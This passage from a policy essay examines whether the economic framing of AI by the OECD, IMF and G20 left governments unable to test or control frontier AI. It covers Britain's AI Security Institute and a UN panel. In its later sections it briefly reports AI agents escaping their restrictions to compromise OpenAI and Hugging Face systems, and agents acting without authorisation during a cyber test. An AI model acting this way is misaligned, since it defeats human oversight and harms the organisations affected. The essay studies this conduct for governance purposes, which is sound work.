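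Both descriptions can be accurate. An employer that already wants to protect its staff can follow the OECD's general steps, but they contain no specific sentence that a union could quote to a reluctant employer. The OECD does address bargaining in at least one place, a web page that directs readers to databases of collective agreements on AI. In November 2026, TUAC was still asking the OECD to do more for people who label training data, many of whom struggle to form unions.

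The G20 now gives workers' rights less attention in its statements on AI. Its 2019 AI principles included labour rights and a fair transition for workers, and its leaders mentioned workers' rights in connection with AI again at Rio de Janeiro in 2024. In Johannesburg a year later, they reaffirmed the principles and praised "robust labour institutions" in their section on employment, but left workers out of their list of issues that AI raises. By September 2026, G20 innovation ministers were promising to prepare workers for "AI-driven transitions", mostly through training.

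Employment is central to the OECD's work, and governments can count the workers covered by collective agreements, so neither a limited mandate nor difficulty of measurement can explain why collective bargaining was left out. Objections may have played a part, since many employers do not want stronger unions, but no record of the negotiations shows who objected. The economic framing alone may explain the omission, since officials who see AI in economic terms turn to retraining and can leave out bargaining without anyone arguing against it.

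### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Unions and human-rights groups also complained that when governments did start to worry about AI's dangers, after 2022, they chose the wrong ones. Just before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The signatories included Amnesty International and the main American and European union confederations.

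The TUC, Britain's union confederation, helped to coordinate the letter, which described the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. The signatories wrote that, meanwhile, algorithms were dismissing workers and profiling loan applicants unfairly, and police were using discredited software to predict crime. Amnesty International UK added that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters, ignoring research that such systems discriminate.

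*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extended the criticism to poorer countries. It argued that people in rich countries worry about future suffering but are ignorant of actual suffering elsewhere, and gave the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predated large language models.

These critics may be right that governments neglect present harms without being right that concern about extinction is the cause. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in steps:

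1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts them.

They found weak evidence for the first step. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Technology executives signed the best-known statement on extinction, but so did many academics, politicians and campaigners with nothing to sell. The second step is doubtful too, because extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. The verdict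 is therefore not neutral, but it doesn't depend on private information.

The best direct evidence comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

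The frightening headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. There was some sign of distraction in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest study.

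The experiments are good evidence of how the public reacts to a few headlines, but they are less informative about governments, because a participant can rate every risk highly while a ministry has a fixed budget. An employee who spends the year testing frontier models can't also spend it auditing welfare software. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a related complaint from researchers who study present harms. They see the people worried about existential risk as better organised and better at recruiting students and placing allies in influential positions. Some of the people they criticise deny that this imbalance exists.

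In international agreements, the two concerns have mostly risen and fallen together, which suggests that they don't compete for space. The G7's 2023 list included bias and privacy as well as self-copying models, and its 2024 communiqué covered company reporting, workers' rights and military AI. At Chapel Hill in 2026, G20 ministers mentioned privacy but left out loss of control, biased algorithms, surveillance at work and collective bargaining. A focus on growth and AI adoption crowded out both concerns. However, adding a sentence to a communiqué takes almost no staff time or money, so these texts can't show whether the two concerns compete for those resources.

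Some people on both sides want to address present harms and future risks together. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that regulators have to deal with both and should do so together. It was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". TUAC (2024) titled the AI chapter of its statement to OECD ministers "Humans in control of artificial intelligence". UNI Global Union's principles for AI at work, which appear in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, call for a global convention as "the most viable guarantee for human survival". Even the letter to Sunak argued that tackling today's harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

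Some measures could serve both sides. A legal right for outsiders to inspect AI systems would help a union whose members were dismissed by an algorithm, as well as an institute testing whether a model interferes with being shut down. Other measures serve only one side. A ban on dismissal by algorithm would not stop a model from copying itself to another company's servers, and a perfect shutdown test would not help a warehouse worker whose software sets an impossible pace.

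## Did the framing affect what governments were able to do?

If the economic framing did lasting harm, the harm should be visible in what governments were able to do once they began to worry about losing control of AI. A government can easily add a sentence to a communiqué, but testing an AI model takes engineers, computers and the cooperation of the company that owns it, and a government can't assemble these in the week after an accident.

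### Policy capacity

In 2015 the public policy scholars Wu, Ramesh and Howlett proposed a framework that helps to make the question precise. They defined policy capacity as the skills and resources a government needs to carry out its policy tasks. Analytical skills let officials understand a problem, operational skills let them get things done, and political skills let them win and keep support. Each kind of skill depends on resources at three levels: the individual, the organisation and the wider system. Applied to frontier AI, the framework might look like this:

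| Skill | Individual official | Organisation | Wider system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Can tell a good shutdown test from a poor one | Has a research team and enough computing power | Universities train specialists, and governments share findings |
| Operational | Can run a test to a deadline | Can get a model before release and keep it secure | Companies and regulators know whom to call after an incident |
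| Political | Can explain the risk to a minister | Has a budget that survives a change of government | The law lets officials demand what companies won't volunteer |

A government can be strong in one kind of policy capacity and weak in another. For example, an institute with excellent engineers can't test a model that its developer won't share. There is also no standard way to measure policy capacity. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a review of the academic literature, found that researchers' definitions and measures of it are fragmented.

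The framing changed what governments could do only if officials read the economic advice, made a different choice because of it, and ended up with different staff, equipment or powers. It isn't enough that the advice came before the testing teams. The best evidence would be a budget paper or a minister's testimony that records such a choice. A comparison of similar governments that did and didn't rely heavily on the IMF and the OECD would also help. Nobody seems to have published such a record or comparison.

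However, what the institutions asked governments to measure is well documented. The record shows what officials would have learned about their own country if they had followed the advice.

### Britain's score on the IMF index

The IMF compiles an AI Preparedness Index for 174 economies. According to the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, its note on the method, the index has four groups of indicators:

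- digital infrastructure, with ten entries, including internet users, secure servers, fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post
- human capital and labour market policies, with 11 entries, including science graduates, retraining and social protection
- innovation and economic integration, with six entries, including research spending, credit to the private sector and tariffs
- regulation and ethics, with two entries, one on how well the law adapts to digital business models and one on government effectiveness, voice and accountability

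IMF staff calculate a country's score in three steps:

1. They put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1, using the formula (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min). If the best-connected country had 100 internet users per 100 people and the worst had 10, a country with 82 would score 0.8.
2. They average the indicators in each group.
3. They average the four groups.

Britain, which went on to build the largest government team for testing advanced AI, scored about 0.72 for infrastructure, 0.68 for human capital, 0.64 for innovation and 0.84 for regulation and ethics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are calculated from each group's contribution to the total, which Khan Global Studies, an Indian exam-preparation company, lists as 0.18, 0.17, 0.16 and 0.21. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, so its score is four times its contribution. The contributions add up to 0.72, and the published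 total is 0.73 because of rounding.

Britain did best on regulation and ethics, but neither indicator in that group measures whether officials can test an AI model or make a company withdraw one. Both are based on surveys of what people think of the law and the government in general. IMF slides show that the ten highest-scoring countries each got between 0.20 and 0.23 out of 0.25 for this group in the index for 2023, when governments had barely begun to test frontier models.

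Closing Britain's testing institute would not directly change any of the 29 entries, but raising research spending by a quarter of the international scale would increase the country's score by about 0.01. A country also scores higher if individual firms set wages flexibly, although the IMF acknowledged that centralised bargaining could encourage retraining and protect workers' rights.

The IMF said its index measured preparedness to adopt AI, not to lead in inventing it, which let it compare Singapore with much poorer countries. It also advised using the index to find areas for improvement, not to rank countries. But an official who hears that a country is "prepared for AI" may not read the method note. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, on an Indian government portal, reported that India ranked 72nd and China 31st.

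Institutions also reuse each other's measures. Several of the 29 entries come from the World Economic Forum, including the one on digital business models. World Bank researchers then used the index to find countries that were better prepared than their economic structure would predict. A choice about what to count can therefore spread without anyone having to defend it again. But a published ranking doesn't show that India or any other country changed its spending.

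### The OECD's index and policy database

The OECD's index, published in February 2026, is much more specific to AI. It combines 28 AI-specific indicators in five components, one for each of the Recommendation's five provisions for governments. The OECD says the index isn't a ranking and doesn't measure overall readiness for AI. So far it covers only OECD members, which leaves out China and India.

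The index's designers had access to people who knew about advanced AI. The expert group met eight times over two years and included people from Stanford's AI institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had also sent a researcher to the OECD's 2022 workshop on existential risk. But they were measuring progress on a text in which governments had made detailed promises about research, data and skills and none about testing, so the index left out testing too. The OECD had hoped to finish the index in time for the 2024 review of the AI Principles, but missed that date by almost two years.

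The OECD's policy database is more flexible because governments can enter whatever they have done. It can include initiatives that an economic index might miss, such as Britain's institute.

| Measure | What improves a country's result | Effect of opening a team to test frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| IMF index | Better internet access, more science graduates, lower tariffs | None directly |
| OECD index | Progress on the five recommendations | Perhaps some credit under governance or international cooperation |
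| OECD policy database | Reporting more initiatives | One more entry, however good the team is |

A minister with £10 million to spend could improve the country's standing on the IMF index by training more engineers, but not by hiring people to examine frontier models. This is a plausible way for a framing to affect capacity, but it doesn't show that any minister reasoned like this.

### Britain builds a testing institute

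The British AI Safety Institute began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them warning that AI was improving ever faster, at a speed even they had not expected, and would greatly affect employment, national security and the work of government. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit.

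The UK government justified its AI Safety Institute almost entirely as a way to build government capacity. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make effective policy. Companies did their own safety research, but to no common standard, and some tests required secret knowledge that only governments had. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* also warned that existing models might be more capable than anyone had been able to assess.

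These statements are the best direct evidence of a gap. Britain had belonged to the OECD, the IMF, the G7 and the G20 throughout the years they published reports on AI and jobs, yet in 2023 its government said it didn't understand the technology well enough.

The British government then built up analytical skills quickly. Its AI Security Institute began testing frontier models in November 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of those tests. The institute examines leading systems before companies release them, briefs allied governments and has awarded more than £15 million in research grants. Its leaders have included a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had attended the OECD's October 2022 workshop while working for OpenAI.

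*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, had similar bodies by November 2026. Several use Inspect, the British institute's free software for testing models. This increases capacity across the wider system, because a government with a small team can run tests that another government has already designed.

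The institute's political capacity is much weaker because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri described how the White House asked AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The British regained access after 17 days. If a company had released a dangerous model during that time, British officials would not have been able to test it until everyone else could.

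Britain also changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* warned that concentrating on misuse alone would be like worrying only about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. The new name could have narrowed the institute's work, as an economic framing might have narrowed the OECD's. But the institute's staff continued to study loss of control, which suggests that a label does not always determine what an organisation does.

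### Shared evidence: the safety report and the UN panel

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. It is useful to governments that can't afford a testing team, though a ministry can't learn from a review whether the agent it is about to buy will stop when ordered to. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described better techniques for training safer models and monitoring what they produce. It also concluded that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain and varies between uses.

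In August 2025 the UN General Assembly added a panel with a much wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts come from every region. Bengio, who had also belonged to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, is a co-chair. The panel chose loss of control as the topic of its first brief on a single subject, published in September 2026.

### Who could assess the 2026 incident?

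*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a paper by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dated 21 September 2026, examines an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past their restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident is a good test of what governments were able to do because researchers had warned about this kind of event and it affected more than one organisation.

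In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control and said that all three had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It concluded only that stopping the agents involved did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones.

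The panel could reach this conclusion because other organisations had already done most of the investigating. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed their findings, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had done its own investigation. The panel contributed expertise and an international membership. It had no power to demand records or order changes, and it offered governments options instead of recommendations.

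National governments were not obviously in a stronger position. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the British Parliament's science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments by companies were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), suggests that any requirements were unclear even in the country with the largest testing team, though it doesn't prove that Britain had no rules.

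None of the eight economic bodies appears to have produced its own technical assessment. The OECD still relied mainly on news reports and companies' yearly answers for information on incidents. The chair of the Financial Stability Board wrote to G20 ministers about frontier AI that August, describing it mainly as a cyber risk to banks.

The panel also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Economic bodies are rather good at this kind of problem. The OECD has spent decades persuading governments to count unemployment and trade in the same way so the results can be compared. If it had started doing this for AI incidents in 2017, the early data would mostly have covered driverless cars and biased software. But by the time an AI agent broke into another company's systems, there might have been an agreed reporting form and a person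 to send it to.

### Objections to the panel's framing

A framing that emphasises loss of control can also leave things out. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery that needed computational fixes. They thought this sidelined the established remedy of holding companies legally liable for the harm they cause.

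Their objection matters for policy capacity. A government that accepts the panel's account might hire alignment researchers, while one that accepts the objection might hire investigators and lawyers. But the two approaches are compatible. The panel itself said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a court would need technical experts to establish what the agents did and what the company could have foreseen.

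There are also questions about the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. The reported ties are a reason to want more than one body able to examine an incident, but they don't show that the panel's findings are wrong. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI probably wouldn't have chosen this subject.

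### The limits of present methods

Even the best-equipped government team, Britain's AI Security Institute, doubts that it could keep up with AI. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained highly uncertain about this. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

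The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 disclosed that agents in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test had acted without authorisation against real people or organisations, and that staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The quick response and public account are signs of operational skill, but a government that wants to test dangerous systems also has to be able to keep them from acting outside the test.

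These limits make it harder to argue that the framing affected what governments were able to do. Suppose the OECD had advised every member in 2017 to set up a team to test advanced AI, and 20 had done so. The teams would have had few capable agents to study for the next five years, and their methods might still have been inadequate in 2026, because money and staff can't always produce knowledge that nobody has yet.

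Governments did not need a scientific breakthrough to build political and operational capacity. Before 2023, they could have prepared, at least in outline, a duty to report incidents, a legal right to examine a model and a list of people to call. All three were still largely missing in 2026. If earlier and more serious advice from the economic bodies could have made a difference, it was probably to this kind of preparation.

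### Mandates, interests, companies and weak evidence

The economic framing is one possible explanation for the gap, and the institutions' mandates are another. Mandates explain why the IMF, which advises finance ministers, did not test AI models, but not why its member governments couldn't. A national government can create an agency to test them, as Britain did within a year of ChatGPT's release.

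Governments' own interests are a more serious rival explanation, because they would reverse cause and effect. The OECD answers to its members, and its members wanted growth. Ulnicane found the emphasis on competitiveness in documents from 2016 to 2018, before the OECD had adopted any AI principles. Perhaps the economic bodies wrote down governments' existing view of AI as a source of growth rather than persuading them of it. Both may be true, since officials who want money for AI research can quote an OECD recommendation they helped to draft. In that case the framing strengthened an existing preference, by an amount that is hard to measure.

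AI companies helped to create the British institute, since three company heads prompted Sunak to act. They have also kept a great deal of control over it, because it depends on their goodwill to see new models. In the letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency. His role gives reason to worry about future decisions, but it doesn't explain why governments had so little capacity in 2022, when AI companies were much smaller.

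Weak evidence best explains why governments and institutions did not take loss of control seriously sooner. Before 2023 there were hardly any capable AI agents, and experts disagreed about whether there ever would be. Governments with different interests and institutions with different mandates nearly all began to take the risk seriously within about two years of ChatGPT's release. A common cause, such as a sudden improvement in the technology, explains this better than a change in how the OECD wrote about AI.

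A lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for what happened later. The IMF can reasonably say that it designed its index before the Bletchley summit. But the OECD published its index in February 2026, after more than two years of government testing, and still built it around five recommendations that don't mention such tests. Evidence was available by then, so the more likely explanation is that the OECD measured what governments had promised in 2019.

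In an interview published in The Star, Leung suggested a further reason for the gap. Leung worried most that the technology was moving faster than governments and the other institutions that have to respond to it. An organisation that takes two years to design an index will tend to miss whatever changes in those two years, whichever framing it uses.

### What the economic bodies contributed

The economic bodies can also argue that they helped. The OECD's definition of AI gave legislators in different countries a common starting point, which is valuable when companies sell the same model everywhere. The G20 got China and the United States to endorse the same general principles. The OECD's foresight work brought together several people who later shaped safety policy, including Leung and Bengio, when few other intergovernmental bodies were interested in the subject.

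Much of what the institutions encouraged is also useful for AI safety. A country without computer scientists, fast internet connections or competent ministries could not run a testing institute. The IMF index measures all three, at least roughly, so a government that followed it would have developed some of what such an institute needs.

The economic argument has even helped to pay for safety work. The AI Security Institute introduced its research by describing AI as the heart of a plan for economic growth, and said the country had to deal with the risks to build public trust and ensure safe adoption. This is almost the same reasoning as in the OECD's 2019 preamble. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out that Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers, already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thinks it could be worth nearly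 £20 billion a year by 2030. A finance minister with no interest in rogue AI might well support testing on economic grounds.

The Prime Minister's Office announced another £500 million in November 2026 for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much would go to testing, so it is unclear whether the money will mostly improve defences against criminals or also help officials examine the models themselves.

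It is less clear how much the safety institutes relied on the economic institutions' earlier work. The British institute recruited its early experts from AI companies and the intelligence services, wrote its own testing software and depended on its own agreements with developers, none of which required an OECD definition. Some of the same people were involved at the OECD and in later safety bodies, which suggests some influence, but they were already prominent in a small field, and governments would probably have found them anyway.

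### What is documented and what is only a correlation

The claims in this debate differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them:

| Claim | Standing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The IMF index omits the ability to test or stop advanced AI | Documented in the list of indicators | Nothing more needed |
| Britain lacked enough of this ability in 2023 | Documented in the government's own account | Similar accounts would show how far this was true elsewhere |
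| Economic advice led governments to fund skills and data instead of testing | Correlation | Budget papers or testimony that give the advice as a reason |
| Earlier advice on control would have produced testing teams sooner | Guess | Probably nothing, though interviews with officials from the time would help |
| The OECD's definition helped lawmakers | Documented in later laws | Nothing more needed |
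| The OECD's expert networks helped governments build testing institutes | Correlation | Accounts from the people who set up the institutes |

Britain was deeply involved in the economic bodies, yet it was the first country to build an institute, once its prime minister had heard a warning from people he took seriously. This is evidence against the claim that the economic framing prevented governments from seeing other risks. The framing may still have delayed Britain's response, because it gave earlier prime ministers plenty to do about AI and no reason to ask whether anyone could stop it.

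If the framing had a larger effect anywhere, it was probably in poorer countries. Britain can call in the heads of three AI companies and recruit from its intelligence services. A government with a handful of technology officials may depend much more on the IMF and the World Bank to define readiness for AI. A researcher could test this by comparing such countries' AI strategies before and after the IMF published its index, to see whether spending moved towards what the index measures and away from what it omits.
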